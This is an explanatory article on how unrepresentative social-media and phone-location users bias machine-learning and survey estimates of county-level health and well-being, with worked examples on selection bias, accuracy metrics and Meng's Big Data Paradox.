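# How unrepresentative platform users bias machine-learning predictions about communities

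## What does it mean to predict a community's health or opinion from online data?

Predicting a community's health or opinion from online data means using people's activity on a platform, such as posts, searches or page views, to estimate a statistic about everyone who lives in a place. That statistic, the community-level outcome, might be a county's death rate from heart disease, its residents' average life satisfaction, or the share of them who approve of the president. Most of the research uses Twitter (now X), because its posts were public and easy to collect in bulk. Much of it concerns the United States, where the usual unit is the county.

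An early study, *Characterizing Geographic Variation in Well-Being Using Tweets* (Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2013), used tweets from about 1,300 counties to predict how satisfied with their lives residents said they were in representative surveys. Adding tweets to data on age, gender, ethnicity, income and education made the predictions more accurate. A later study, *Predicting U.S. county opioid poisoning mortality from multi-modal social media*, used 1.5 billion tweets from 6 million users to predict overdose deaths.

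The people who post are not a cross-section of their neighbours. How much that matters depends on what a researcher does with the posts.

### Why not simply ask people?

Surveys rarely collect enough answers in a single county to describe it precisely. The main US source on local health is the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS), a large survey that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed to describe states. In *Hierarchical Bayes small area estimation for county-level health prevalence*, Erciulescu, Li and colleagues (2022) examined its 2018 question about whether people have a personal doctor. Of 3,142 counties, 3,115 had some data, but only 213 had 500 or more respondents. A simple random sample of 500 people estimates a 50% share to within about 4 percentage points. With 50 people the margin is about 14 points, which is larger than most of the differences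 between counties that a health department would want to detect.

The CDC publishes county health figures, but for most survey-based measures it estimates them with a model. Its PLACES project, which covered 40 such measures in the 2025 release, estimates each person's chance of having a condition from their age, sex, race, education and county poverty rate, adjusts for state and county, and then applies those chances to census counts. So the ground truth, the official figure researchers use to train or check a prediction, is sometimes itself an estimate. Death rates are more reliable because they come from death records.

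Surveys are also expensive, and their results arrive late. Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter*, call well-being surveys "time and resource intensive". Even national surveys are under pressure. The US federal government plans to shrink its National Health Interview Survey dramatically, according to ABC News' *Americans with disabilities worry about proposed changes to major national health survey* (2026). Posts accumulate whether or not anyone is studying them. Kjell, Giorgi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Well-Being Measurement with Social Media Across Space, Time and Cultures*, point out that researchers can therefore go back after a natural disaster and work out how people in the area felt beforehand, which no new survey can do. They also hope for estimates by county and month, though they build these methods and may be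 optimistic about them.

### From posts to a prediction

In *The Remarkable Benefit of User-Level Aggregation for Lexical-based Population-Level Predictions*, Giorgi, Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues (2018) set out a method that could estimate a county's death rate from heart disease if nobody had published it. Several later county studies have reused the method.

The researchers began with a random 10% of all tweets from July 2009 to April 2014 and a random 1% from then until February 2015, about 37.6 billion tweets in total. They used a tweet's latitude and longitude to identify its county when these were attached. Otherwise, they tried to match the free-text location in the user's profile to a city and then a county, discarding doubtful matches. They then assigned each user to the county of that user's earliest located tweet. Only 1.78 billion tweets, under 5% of the total, were matched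 to a US county, and 1.64 billion of those were in English. Many of the unmatched tweets came from abroad.

The next job was to turn text into numbers. For each user, the researchers divided the number of times a word appeared by the total number of words. Someone who wrote "tired" 6 times in 2,000 words gets a score of 0.003 for "tired". The county's score is the plain average over its users:

county score for a word = (sum of the users' relative frequencies for that word) ÷ (number of users)

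Averaging over users improved the predictions a good deal. Earlier studies had mostly pooled all of a county's tweets, so an account with 5,000 tweets counted a hundred times as much as one with 50. When Giorgi and colleagues gave every user equal weight instead, the correlation between predicted and surveyed life satisfaction rose from .37 to .47, and for median income it rose from .73 to .82. Much of the difference came from a minority of very active accounts, some of them organisations or bots. Excluding the roughly 612,000 most active accounts brought the correlations from pooled tweets most of the way up to the per-user figures.

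The team released the county averages, but not the tweets, as the County Tweet Lexical Bank. It includes only users with at least 30 posts and counties with at least 100 such users, which leaves 2,041 counties. The 2018 paper reports 5.25 million users, while *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media* (Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues, 2021) reports 6.06 million for the version it used. Much of the evidence on whether reweighting helps comes from this one dataset.

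Each county is now represented by about 25,000 word frequencies, far too many to relate to the death rates of about 2,000 counties. In the 2021 version, the researchers condensed these frequencies into 2,000 topics, which are groups of words that tend to appear together. An algorithm had found the topics in about 15 million Facebook posts. The researchers dropped topics that hardly varied or had no correlation with the outcome, and compressed the rest further.

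Then comes the supervised model, one that researchers fit to counties where they already know the answer. The usual choice is ridge regression. Like ordinary linear regression, it predicts the death rate as a weighted sum of the county's language scores:

predicted rate = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Ordinary regression picks the weights b that minimise the squared errors. With hundreds of scores and not many more counties, some of those weights will fit coincidences. For example, if three high-mortality counties happen to tweet a lot about a local football team, football gets a large weight. Ridge regression minimises the squared errors plus a penalty, λ(b₁² + b₂² + … + bₖ²), so it keeps a weight large only if doing so reduces the errors by more than it adds to the penalty. A bigger λ makes the weights smaller and moves the predictions closer to the average of all counties.

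To test the predictions, the researchers split the counties into ten groups, fitted the model on nine and predicted the tenth, repeating this until they had predicted every group. The example county's own death rate was therefore not used to fit the weights behind its prediction. But the tweets and death rates for all the counties come from the same years, so the test shows how well the model can fill in a missing county, not how well it can forecast next year's deaths.

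### Reading the accuracy figures

Nearly all these studies report Pearson's r, the correlation between the predicted and the official figures. For predictions p and official values y across counties,

r = Σ(p − p̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where the bars mark averages. It runs from −1 to 1. An r of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 means no linear relationship, and a negative value means that counties with higher predictions tend to have lower true values.

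The other common measure, R², compares the model's squared errors with those of someone who guesses the average for every county:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − p)² ÷ Σ(y − ȳ)²

An R² of .56 means that the model's squared error is 56% lower than if it had predicted the average for every county. If the predictions are not systematically too high or low, or too spread out or compressed, R² equals the square of the correlation r. The correlation of .75 that Giorgi and colleagues found for heart disease then gives an R² of about .56, and their .47 for life satisfaction gives only .22. Heart-disease death rates in their counties have a standard deviation of about 46 per 100,000, so at r = .75 the typical error is still about 30 per 100,000.

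Correlation is unaffected by adding a constant error to every prediction, which is a serious limitation when samples are unrepresentative. If three counties have true rates of 150, 190 and 230, and the predictions are 250, 290 and 330, the correlation (r) is 1 even though every prediction is too high by 100. R², which accounts for the size of the errors, is about −8. If a platform's users skewed every county's figure by the same amount, the predictions could therefore correlate very well with the true rates while being wrong for every county.

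A low r can result from the survey data as well as from the model. County averages for life satisfaction in the 2018 data range only from 3.26 to 3.51. With so little real variation, noise in the survey limits how closely any prediction can match those averages.

### Two uses of the same posts

In direct measurement, a researcher treats the average among platform users as the average for their community. *Mapping Language Literacy At Scale* (2023) scores each Facebook user by how often words from a chosen list appear in their public posts, then averages the scores of all active users in a county or region that has at least 1,000 of them. The Hedonometer, a long-running project that tracks American happiness, similarly scores the words in a random stream of tweets using a list of about 10,000 words that people have rated from sad to happy. Neither calculation uses official statistics. If the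 users are unusually young, the result describes that younger group rather than the whole community.

Supervised prediction uses the users' language only as a correlate of the outcome. Heart disease mostly kills older people, who are scarce on Twitter, but young people's tweets about being tired and bored can still help predict deaths from it if places where young people write like that also tend to be places where older people die early. For this to work, the link between the users' words and the outcome must be much the same in the example county as in the others. The regression could allow for Twitter's users being young if they were equally young everywhere, but a mix of users that changes from county to county is harder to deal with.

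Jaidka and colleagues tried both approaches on the same tweets, from 1,208 counties, and compared the results with 1.73 million responses to a Gallup survey. Scoring the tweets directly with word lists gave correlations in the wrong direction. Counties that used more positive words, according to a popular psychological dictionary called LIWC, had lower life satisfaction (r = −.21), and the correlation for the Hedonometer's list was −.27. Models that the team trained on the Gallup results reached correlations of .51 to .64.

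The comparison was somewhat unequal, as the team acknowledge, because the trained models learned from the Gallup answers and the word lists did not. But a sentiment model that other researchers had trained on labelled sentences, without any county surveys, also gave estimates that correlated with the Gallup results in the right direction. So the word lists had a problem of their own, and the team traced much of it to a few very common words. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of the positive words counted using the LIWC dictionary, and people used them more in poorer and less contented counties.

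### Who gets counted, and what their words mean

The target population is everyone the prediction is supposed to describe, such as all adults in a county. The user sample is the platform users whose data reach the model after filtering. Giorgi and colleagues (2021) write d for a person's demographic traits (age, gender, income and education). For each county, P(d) is the mix of those traits in the population, and Q(d) is the mix in the sample.

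Suppose 20% of the county's adults are under 30, but 60% of its Twitter users are. For that age group, P is .2 and Q is .6. Suppose also that the under-30s would average 6 on a ten-point satisfaction question and everyone else 7. The true county average is .2 × 6 + .8 × 7 = 6.8, while the users' average is .6 × 6 + .4 × 7 = 6.4. The 0.4 difference is selection bias, which is error that arises because the people in the sample differ systematically from the target population. If both age groups averaged 7, the sample would be just as unrepresentative, but the error would be zero. The mismatch between P and Q biases the estimate only when it involves something related to the outcome. Even a sample with the right demographic mix can be biased, because a 25-year-old who tweets may differ from a 25-year-old with the same income who does not.

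Selection bias is one of several kinds of error in these predictions. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) adapts a scheme that survey researchers have long used to list errors, and divides them into two kinds. Errors of representation concern who is in the data. In the paper's running example, a study of presidential approval collects tweets by keyword and so misses teenagers who use another name for the president. Errors of measurement concern what the data mean. The same study may count a warm tweet about the president's private life as approval, even though the person who wrote it thinks he is doing the job badly.

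The two families need different repairs. Giving some users more weight changes how much each user counts, but not what "lol" means in Mississippi. When Jaidka and colleagues reweighted both the tweets and the Gallup responses to match the census, the correlations changed by no more than .10. Removing three words from the LIWC dictionary moved its correlation with happiness from −.13 to .13. In that case, at least, the wrong sign came more from the words than from who was tweeting.

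With some kinds of data, nobody can check who was counted. Sen and colleagues discuss a 2014 study that estimated flu rates from hourly views of 32 Wikipedia articles. The public counts contain nothing about the readers, so researchers can't work out Q(d), or even tell whether fifty views came from fifty people or one.

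## How do platform users differ from the people around them?

Nobody can find out who read the Wikipedia articles used in that flu study, but surveys give a fairly good picture of who uses social media. Between January and June 2026, Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked 5,511 adults which platforms they ever use. Eighteen percent said they used X. The share was 31% among people aged 18 to 29 and 7% among those 65 and over. It was 14% among adults with incomes under $30,000 and 24% among those with incomes of $100,000 or more. Use was also more common in urban areas (21%) than in rural ones (14%), among men (23%) than women (14%), and among Black adults (25%) than white adults (16%).

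The margin of error is 1.8 points for all adults and wider for each subgroup, so small differences mean little. For example, 17% of people earning $30,000 to $69,999 use X, compared with 15% in the next bracket up, but that difference is probably sampling error. The gap between young and old is far too large to be sampling error.

Other platforms overrepresent different groups. The table shows the percentage of each group that ever uses each of four platforms, from the same 2026 survey.

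| Platform | Aged 18–29 | Aged 65+ | Under $30,000 | $100,000+ | Urban | Rural | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 31 | 7 | 14 | 24 | 21 | 14 | 23 | 14 |
| Facebook | 69 | 59 | 69 | 70 | 67 | 76 | 63 | 77 |
| TikTok | 65 | 11 | 44 | 29 | 43 | 38 | 31 | 43 |
| Nextdoor | 10 | 18 | 9 | 23 | 15 | 11 | 14 | 21 |

People with higher incomes are less likely to use TikTok and more likely to use Nextdoor, a network for neighbors. Someone who studied the same county through both would probably get a poorer-than-average sample from TikTok and a richer-than-average one from Nextdoor. Facebook comes closest to a cross-section. Seventy percent of adults use it, with almost no difference by income, although women use it more than men, and rural residents more than city dwellers.

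Even if each age group used X at the same rate everywhere, the overrepresentation of young adults among its users would differ from county to county. In an invented retirement county, 10% of adults are under 30, 25% are 30 to 49, 25% are 50 to 64 and 40% are older. At the national rates for those groups (31%, 20%, 17% and 7%), about 15% of the county's adults would use X, and 20% of those users would be under 30, twice young adults' share of the county's adults. In an invented college county, where the four groups make up 40%, 30%, 15% and 15% of adults, 22% of adults would use X and 56% of those users would be under 30, only 1.4 times their share. A single national correction for this overrepresentation would therefore be wrong in at least one of the two counties.

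Pew's question also counts people who look at X once a month and never write anything. *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reports a separate Pew survey of 5,123 adults about daily visits. Only 10% visited X every day (15% of men and 6% of women). Daily use barely differed by income, at 10% of lower-income adults and 11% of middle- and upper-income adults. The two surveys divide income differently, so they can only be compared roughly, but daily users of X may be less affluent than account holders overall.

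### How X's user base has changed

According to Pew's surveys, 13% of US adults used Twitter in 2012 and 24% did in 2018. The share using X, as Twitter is now called, was 21% in 2025 and 18% in 2026. Pew switched from phone interviews to web and paper questionnaires in 2023 and later added a phone option, so the long-term trend is approximate. The drop from 2025 to 2026 is slightly larger than sampling error would usually produce with about 5,000 people in each survey.

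The balance of men and women on Twitter, now X, has shifted back and forth. In *Understanding the Demographics of Twitter Users*, Mislove, Lehmann and colleagues (2011) compared the first names on about 3.3 million US accounts, collected up to August 2009, with lists of popular baby names. Of the 64% that matched, 72% had a male name. They acknowledge that this method would miss more women than men if women were less willing to give their real names. The imbalance was shrinking among people who had joined more recently, and in the Pew figures that Giorgi and colleagues used for 2013 to 2016, women were 48% of Twitter's users. In 2026, men were again a clear majority. The usage rates were 23% for men and 14% for women, and since there are about as many women as men, roughly 62% of X's adult users are men.

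Party balance has changed faster. In 2019, Twitter's users were more likely than the general public to be Democrats. In 2023, 26% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans used the platform (each group includes independents who lean toward that party). In 2025, 19% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans did, and in 2026 the shares were nearly equal, at 19% and 20%.

The partisan shift on X was apparently much larger among people who post than among users in general. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2026) compared two rounds of the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. Visiting and posting on X fell by nearly half between 2020 and 2024, mainly because Democrats withdrew. Among those who still posted, the partisan balance swung by more than 70 percentage points towards Republicans. The exact size of the swing is uncertain because posters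 are a small part of any national sample. Still, posters matter more than silent readers here, because a language model of a county can only use what people write.

These changes make the research dated. The County Tweet Lexical Bank ends in February 2015, when the platform had about as many women as men. Anyone using a model fitted to those tweets on today's posts must assume that the old links between words and health still hold, even though users are now mostly male and their politics have shifted.

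### Who does the posting

The people who post most on a platform can differ from its other users. *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (Wojcik and Hughes, 2019), a study of US adults on Twitter, found that the most prolific 10% wrote 80% of the tweets. Next TV's *Survey*, citing figures from the study, reports that a typical member of that top tenth posted 138 times a month, while the median user posted twice. Women made up 65% of the top tenth and 48% of everyone else, and the top tenth also wrote more about politics.

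By those numbers, women were about half of the users but wrote about 62% of the tweets, assuming that women and men posted equally often within the top tenth and equally often within the rest. A researcher who pooled all the tweets would then have had a mostly female sample. The figures are from 2019, and the gender balance among heavy posters on X has probably changed since.

Giorgi and colleagues weight each user equally, which removes the extra influence of the most active tenth but still leaves out people who rarely post. The County Tweet Lexical Bank draws mostly on a random tenth of all tweets, so an account that posted twice a month throughout the collection period would have about 12 tweets in the sample, well short of the 30-post minimum. If the typical user in those years posted as rarely as the typical user in 2019, the dataset excludes at least half of the people on Twitter, in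 addition to those who never joined.

### Who can be placed on a map

The two clues that place a tweet in a county, its coordinates and the location in the user's profile, lead to somewhat different people.

In *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data*, Pavalanathan and Eisenstein (2015) compared Twitter users who attached coordinates to their messages with users located by their profiles, in the ten largest US metropolitan areas. Only 1.24% of the messages they collected carried coordinates. They estimated users' ages and genders from first names, using Social Security records of how many people born each year have each name. By these estimates, users who attached coordinates were 36.2 years old on average and 51.5% female, while users located by profile were 38.4 years old on average and 49.3% female. Both ages are too high because the method assigns too many users to age groups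 that rarely tweet, such as the very old, but the two-year difference should be more reliable.

The two-year age difference is small compared with the gap between Twitter's users and everyone else. The difference in language was larger than the ages might suggest. People who attached coordinates posted more than people located by their profiles, and they used distinctive local slang and spellings about 50% more often. The choice between coordinates and profiles therefore directly changes the data for a model that works from word frequencies. Pavalanathan and Eisenstein matched only standard place names in profiles, so they could not locate someone who wrote "Pixburgh" or "ATL", and they point out that this may remove people who write informally.

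Cities are overrepresented whichever clue researchers use to locate users. Mislove and colleagues located 3.3 million users from their profiles. These users equaled 1.15% of the US population, but the rate in the median county was only 0.32%. Of the counties with more than 100,000 residents, 93.5% were above that median rate, compared with 40.8% of smaller counties. The typical rate in counties of about a million people was roughly ten times the rate in counties of about a thousand.

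Hecht and Stephens (2014), in *A Tale of Cities*, collected 56.7 million tweets with coordinates over 25 days in 2013. Urban areas produced 5.3 times as many of these tweets per resident as rural areas. Urban areas also had 24.4 times as many users per resident as rural areas on Foursquare, an app for announcing which bar or shop you are in.

To count Twitter users rather than tweets, Hecht and Stephens had to decide where people lived. Otherwise, a San Franciscan who spent five days tweeting from Yosemite could be counted as a resident of a very rural county. When they assigned each person to the county with most of that person's tweets, the most urban counties had 3.5 times as many users per resident as the most rural. The ratio was 2.7 when they instead counted people as local to any county where they had tweeted at least ten days apart. Both ratios are well above the 1.5 in Pew's 2026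 figures for everyone who uses X. The dates and the definitions of "urban" differ, but rural users were probably also less inclined to attach a location to their tweets.

Giorgi and colleagues use another rule, assigning each user the location of their earliest tweet with a known location. *Population Bias in Geotagged Tweets* (Malik, Lamba and colleagues, 2015) says a similar rule "has no motivation beyond convenience". This kind of rule probably does less harm in the County Tweet Lexical Bank, where many locations come from profiles and do not change when the user goes on holiday.

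Malik and colleagues tested whether people who attach coordinates are spread randomly over the population. They used 2.6 million users from 2013 and about 216,000 census block groups, small areas that the Census Bureau designs to have roughly similar populations. If users were a constant fraction of residents, plus some noise, then in the equation

log(users) = β₀ + β₁ × log(population)

the slope β₁ would be 1. As a check, the team put the number of men in place of the number of users and got a slope of almost exactly 1, with population explaining 97.5% of the variation. For users the slope was 0.49 and population explained 11%. A slope of 0.49 means that a block group with twice as many residents has only about 40% more users.

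Travel explains some of this. The block groups where the most people had sent tweets were the Las Vegas Strip, with 28,280 users, and Los Angeles International Airport, with 23,100. The most populous block group with no tweets was in San Quentin State Prison. The team assigned each user to one home area before fitting the equation, but airports still ended up with more Twitter users assigned to them than residents counted in the census.

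They then added other characteristics of each area to the equation. Areas with 1% more residents aged 18 to 29 tended to have about 0.39% more users. (The paper's text gives this as 39%, a misreading of the coefficient.) Areas with a median income $10,000 higher tended to have about 1.7% more users, and those with larger rural populations tended to have fewer. Total population no longer predicted the number of users, a result the paper includes in its abstract. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the equation already included the number of residents in every age group from 10 up.

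These findings also describe areas, not individuals. Areas with more Black residents had more users, other things equal, but those users may not have been Black. Mislove and colleagues had tried to infer individual users' race from their surnames, and found that Black users were underrepresented in the South and Midwest, Hispanic users were underrepresented in the Southwest, and white users were overrepresented in many large cities. Because surnames are a weak guide to race, the team compared counties only with each other. Together, the two studies suggest that the relationship between race and Twitter use varies by region. Jiang, Li and Ye criticize earlier work more generally in *Understanding demographic and socioeconomic biases of geotagged Twitter users*, arguing that a single national model cannot capture how the skew changes from region to region.

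Some of the accounts were not people. Tsou and Zhang (2017), in *Identifying Data Noises, User Biases, and System Errors in Geo-tagged Twitter Messages*, checked which software had sent each geotagged tweet. They classed 29% of the tweets in San Diego and 53% of those in Columbus, Ohio, as spam or automated posts. Differences between the two cities' tweets would therefore partly reflect how many came from bots.

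Most of these studies could not be repeated now, because Twitter announced in June 2019 that it was removing the option to attach exact coordinates. Users could still tag a place, usually a city, or write a location in their profile. *Changes in Twitter geolocations* (Kruspe, Rode-Hasinger and colleagues, 2021) reports that in a week of tweets from August 2021, only 6% of those with any location had coordinates. Even before the change, most tweets with coordinates came from Instagram, which passed on a place the user had picked from a list, whether or not they were near it. The loss is tolerable for county predictions, since a city name is usually enough to identify the county. But detailed findings about who attached coordinates now describe a group that has mostly disappeared.

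### Whose words and which counties survive the filters

Researchers then discard more of the data. Giorgi and colleagues kept only tweets that software had identified as English, which removed about 140 million tweets they had already matched to a US county. Many of these were presumably in Spanish or another language, but some were probably in English. The researchers note that language filters make errors on regional and ethnic dialects, such as African-American English, and so may partly exclude some racial groups.

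This type of loss is hard to see afterwards. Suppose a user has 40 tweets in the collection and the software rejects a third of them because of their spelling and grammar. About 27 are left, so the account falls below the minimum of 30, while a neighbour with 40 tweets in standard English stays in the sample. The Black users who remain would then be those whose writing is closest to standard English, and giving each of them more weight would not recover what the others wrote.

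Giorgi and colleagues used tweets to estimate the age and education of users in the County Tweet Lexical Bank. By their estimates, the average county's sample had a median age of 22, compared with 39 in the census, and 40% of its users had a bachelor's degree, compared with 22% of residents. The age estimate is probably too low, since Pew's surveys from those years imply a median of about 29 for Twitter users nationally.

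The last filter removes whole counties. An average over a handful of users is mostly noise, so researchers set a minimum number of users per county. The County Tweet Lexical Bank's minimum of 100 left 2,041 counties and excluded about 1,100, roughly a third of the total. Its 6.06 million users were around 1.9% of the US population, and at that rate a county would need about 5,200 residents to qualify. A rural county where people used Twitter at a third of the national rate would need nearly 16,000.

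Measuring over shorter periods excludes many more counties. In *Robust language-based mental health assessments in time and space through social media*, Mangalik, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024) used about a billion tweets by 2 million users to estimate depression and anxiety, aiming to score each county every week. To decide how many users a weekly score needed, they measured how closely scores from separate halves of the same data agreed. On a scale where 1 means that the two halves have the same average, agreement exceeded 0.8 with 50 users and reached 0.9 with 200. Only 725 counties (23% of all US counties) ever had 50 users in a week, and 366 (12%) had 200.

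The Gallup survey that Mangalik and colleagues used for comparison did worse. No county had more than 100 respondents in a week, so tweets do offer detail that the survey could not. But the counties that drop out of the Twitter data are mostly small and rural, and a national survey also has the fewest respondents in small counties. Twitter therefore adds the least in places where health departments already have the least information. For some of their maps, Mangalik and colleagues merge counties that are too small into larger units. This makes the estimates more stable, but they no longer describe any single county.

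### Phone locations show a similar pattern

Phone-location data come from apps that record where a phone is. Companies collect the records, and researchers use them to estimate where people live and travel. People don't have to write anything to be included, so it doesn't matter who posts or in what dialect, but the data still represent some groups better than others.

den Nijs, Omodei and Sekara (2025), in *Data Bias in Human Mobility is a Universal Phenomenon*, studied one company's records for the ten largest US cities in April 2019. In New York, 20% of the users produced about 60% of the data points. The Gini index, which is 0 when everyone contributes equally and approaches 1 when one person contributes everything, was 0.54. The index for income in the city was 0.55.

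The company didn't know its users' demographics, so the researchers inferred each person's home area from the location records and used census data on those areas to predict how many data points the median resident would produce. Poverty, ethnicity, education, age and gender together explained 37% to 65% of the variation, depending on the city. Areas with more poverty or more Black residents generally produced less data. In New York, either characteristic could lower the prediction by up to 13% relative to the median area.

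The effect of each characteristic varied widely between cities. High poverty lowered the prediction by up to 14.5% in Phoenix but by no more than 4.9% in San Jose. For education, even the direction changed, with areas with many graduates producing up to 7% less data in New York and up to 25% more in San Antonio. When the researchers trained a model on nine cities and tested it on the tenth, it did considerably worse on the new city in five of the ten cases, including New York and Los Angeles. So a correction worked out in one city may be wrong in another, even when both use the same company's data. Because the demographic data describe areas rather than individuals, the study can't show whether poor people themselves leave fewer records or something else about their neighbourhoods is responsible.

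*One country, multiple portraits* (Cabrera, Rowe and colleagues, 2026) compares two sets of phone location data with the 2020 census in all 2,478 Mexican municipalities. One set came from Facebook's app and the other from Veraset, a company that combines records from many apps. The study defines a municipality's coverage as its number of users divided by its number of residents, and its bias as 1 minus coverage. A municipality with 10,000 residents and 2,000 users has a coverage of 0.2 and a bias of 0.8.

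Facebook's coverage was between 10 and 100 times higher than Veraset's, and more even. Its Gini index across municipalities was 0.12, compared with 0.28 for Veraset. Facebook's coverage was almost unrelated to a municipality's population (r = .07), whereas Veraset's tended to be higher in larger municipalities (r = .51). Some of Facebook's evenness may arise because Meta, its owner, smooths the figures to protect privacy before releasing them.

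Neighbouring municipalities also tended to have similar levels of bias. Cabrera and colleagues measured this with Moran's I, the slope of the line they got when they plotted each municipality's bias against the average bias of its neighbours. A value near 0 means that neighbours are no more alike than distant places, and a value near 1 means that they are very similar. Moran's I was 0.62 for Veraset and 0.28 for Facebook. Municipalities that Veraset covers poorly therefore tend to be near others that it covers poorly, so coverage can be thin across whole regions, and averaging over a larger area would do little to fix that.

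The best predictors of bias also differed between the sources. Internet access and material wealth best predicted where Veraset's coverage was low, while age structure and other population characteristics mattered more for Facebook. For both sources, predictions improved when the model also included the bias of neighbouring municipalities, so the census characteristics did not fully explain the bias. The improvement was larger for Facebook. Its data are more even than Veraset's, but census characteristics explain less of the regional pattern that remains.

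## How does an unrepresentative user base distort a prediction?

An invented county shows how large selection bias can be.

In County A, 40% of adults are young and 60% are older. Ten percent of the young and 30% of the older adults are in poor health, so the true rate of poor health is

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%

A platform attracts 30% of the young and 10% of the older adults. Out of every 1,000 adults, 120 young people and 60 older people use it, so two-thirds of the users are young. If a researcher somehow knew the health of every user, the rate among them would be

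⅔ × 10% + ⅓ × 30% = 16.7%

That is 5.3 points too low. The users in each age group are exactly as healthy as other people their age, so the whole error comes from the mix of ages.

### Which skews can a supervised model absorb?

Direct measurement would give 16.7% for County A. If researchers instead train a supervised model on the official rates of many counties like A, the model will in effect add 5.3 points to whatever the users' rate is.

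County B has the same age mix and platform habits as A, but poor health is 5 points more common in both age groups. Its true rate is 27% and its users' rate is 21.7%, so adding 5.3 points to the users' rate gives the right answer. The prediction is accurate even though B's users are as unrepresentative as A's.

County C has exactly the same people as A, but only 2.5% of its older residents use the platform, perhaps because its broadband is poor. As a result, eight in nine users are young, and the rate among users is 12.2%. The model adds its 5.3 points and predicts 17.5%, but the true rate is 22%.

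| County | Young share of adults | Young who use platform | Older who use platform | Poor health, young | Poor health, older | True rate | Users' rate | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 22.0 | 16.7 | 22.0 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 10 | 15 | 35 | 27.0 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| C | 40 | 30 | 2.5 | 10 | 30 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 17.5 |
| D | 73 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 15.5 | 12.2 | 17.5 |

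(All figures are percentages.)

A model that detects from their language that C's users are unusually young, and raises its prediction to compensate, may still be wrong, because users can also be young in a county where most adults are young. In county D, platform habits are the same as in A, but 73% of adults are young, perhaps because of a large university. D's users have the same mix of ages and the same health as C's, yet its true rate is only 15.5%. A model that receives only the users' posts must make the same prediction for both counties. Since their true rates are 6.5 points apart, that prediction will be wrong by at least 3 points in one of them.

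So a supervised model can correct for a skew that is the same everywhere, but not for one that varies between places in ways its inputs don't capture. Census figures on age would distinguish C from D, and weights based on them can correct the skew in this example. The weights would not help if the older people who use the platform in C were also healthier than those who don't.

In practice, researchers rarely know the users' health. They work from word frequencies, which are distorted in the same way. If older people write "surgery" more often than young people, the average frequency of "surgery" will be lower in C than in A, although the residents are identical. A model that links the word to poor health will then underestimate poor health in C.

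### How many random people is a biased sample worth?

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error in a sample average:

users' average − true average = ρ × √[(1 − f) ÷ f] × σ

Here f is the share of the population that the data include, which is 0.18 in County A. The standard deviation of the outcome across the whole population is σ. For a yes/no outcome with a true rate of 22%, it is √(0.22 × 0.78) = 0.414. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation between being in the data and having the outcome. To calculate it, give every adult in the county a 1 or a 0 for using the platform and another 1 or 0 for being in poor health, and correlate the two columns. In County A it is about −0.06, and

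−0.06 × 2.13 × 0.414 = −0.053

which is the error of 5.3 points.

The formula follows from algebra alone, so it needs no assumptions about how people came to be in the data. If health and platform use were unrelated in County A, 0.18 × 0.22 = 3.96% of adults would be both users and in poor health. The actual share is 3%. The difference, −0.96 points, is the covariance between platform use and poor health, and dividing it by f gives the error of −5.3 points. In Meng's version, the covariance appears as ρ × √[f(1 − f)] × σ before the division by f.

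A correlation of −0.06 would strike most researchers as negligible. To show what it costs, Meng works out the effective sample size, the size of the simple random sample that would have the same expected squared error. For all but tiny populations it is very nearly

effective sample size = [f ÷ (1 − f)] × (1 ÷ ρ²)

County A's users are about as informative as 60 randomly chosen people. The formula does not include the number of residents, so this is true whether the county has 1,800 users among 10,000 adults or 180,000 users among a million. County C's users are about as informative as 18 randomly chosen people.

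Extra users make a careless analyst more confident in a wrong estimate. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." For an estimated rate of 16.7%, the 95% margin of error is 1.7 points with 1,800 users and less than 0.2 points with 180,000. Both intervals miss the true rate of 22%. The error is about 3 times the margin in the smaller sample and about 30 times the margin in the larger one.

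His main example is the 2016 US presidential election. Data from a large academic survey suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between answering the survey and supporting Donald Trump. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would estimate Trump's support only as accurately as a random sample of about 400. If the correlation were 0.05, even answers from half of all eligible voters, or about 115 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of 400.

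Researchers cannot calculate ρ from the sample alone, because the sample has no data on the people left out of it. The calculation requires the true average, and a researcher who has that doesn't need the estimate. The formula is therefore most useful for checking a data source on a question where the answer is known, which gives some idea of how wrong the source may be on other questions. The formula also assumes that the data about each person are accurate.

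### A survey with 250,000 responses a week

COVID-19 vaccination offered a rare chance for such a check because the CDC collected counts of first doses from every state. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, including Meng, compared those counts with three surveys conducted between January and May 2021.

The largest survey, run by Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group with Facebook, invited a random selection of Facebook's active users and received about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse contacted households by text and email and received about 75,000 responses per round. The Axios–Ipsos poll had only about 1,000 per round, but Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none.

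By mid-May, the Facebook survey overestimated the share of adults with at least one vaccine dose by 17 percentage points, and the Household Pulse overestimated it by 14. Axios–Ipsos was about 4 points too high, and the CDC figure fell within its margin of error in 10 of 11 rounds. In April, the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10, even though the margin of error calculated from its number of responses was only about 0.2 points.

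The CDC's counts were imperfect too, since some states reported late. Bradley and colleagues redid their calculations assuming the counts were off by 5% in either direction, and the Facebook survey's error was still between 14 and 20 points.

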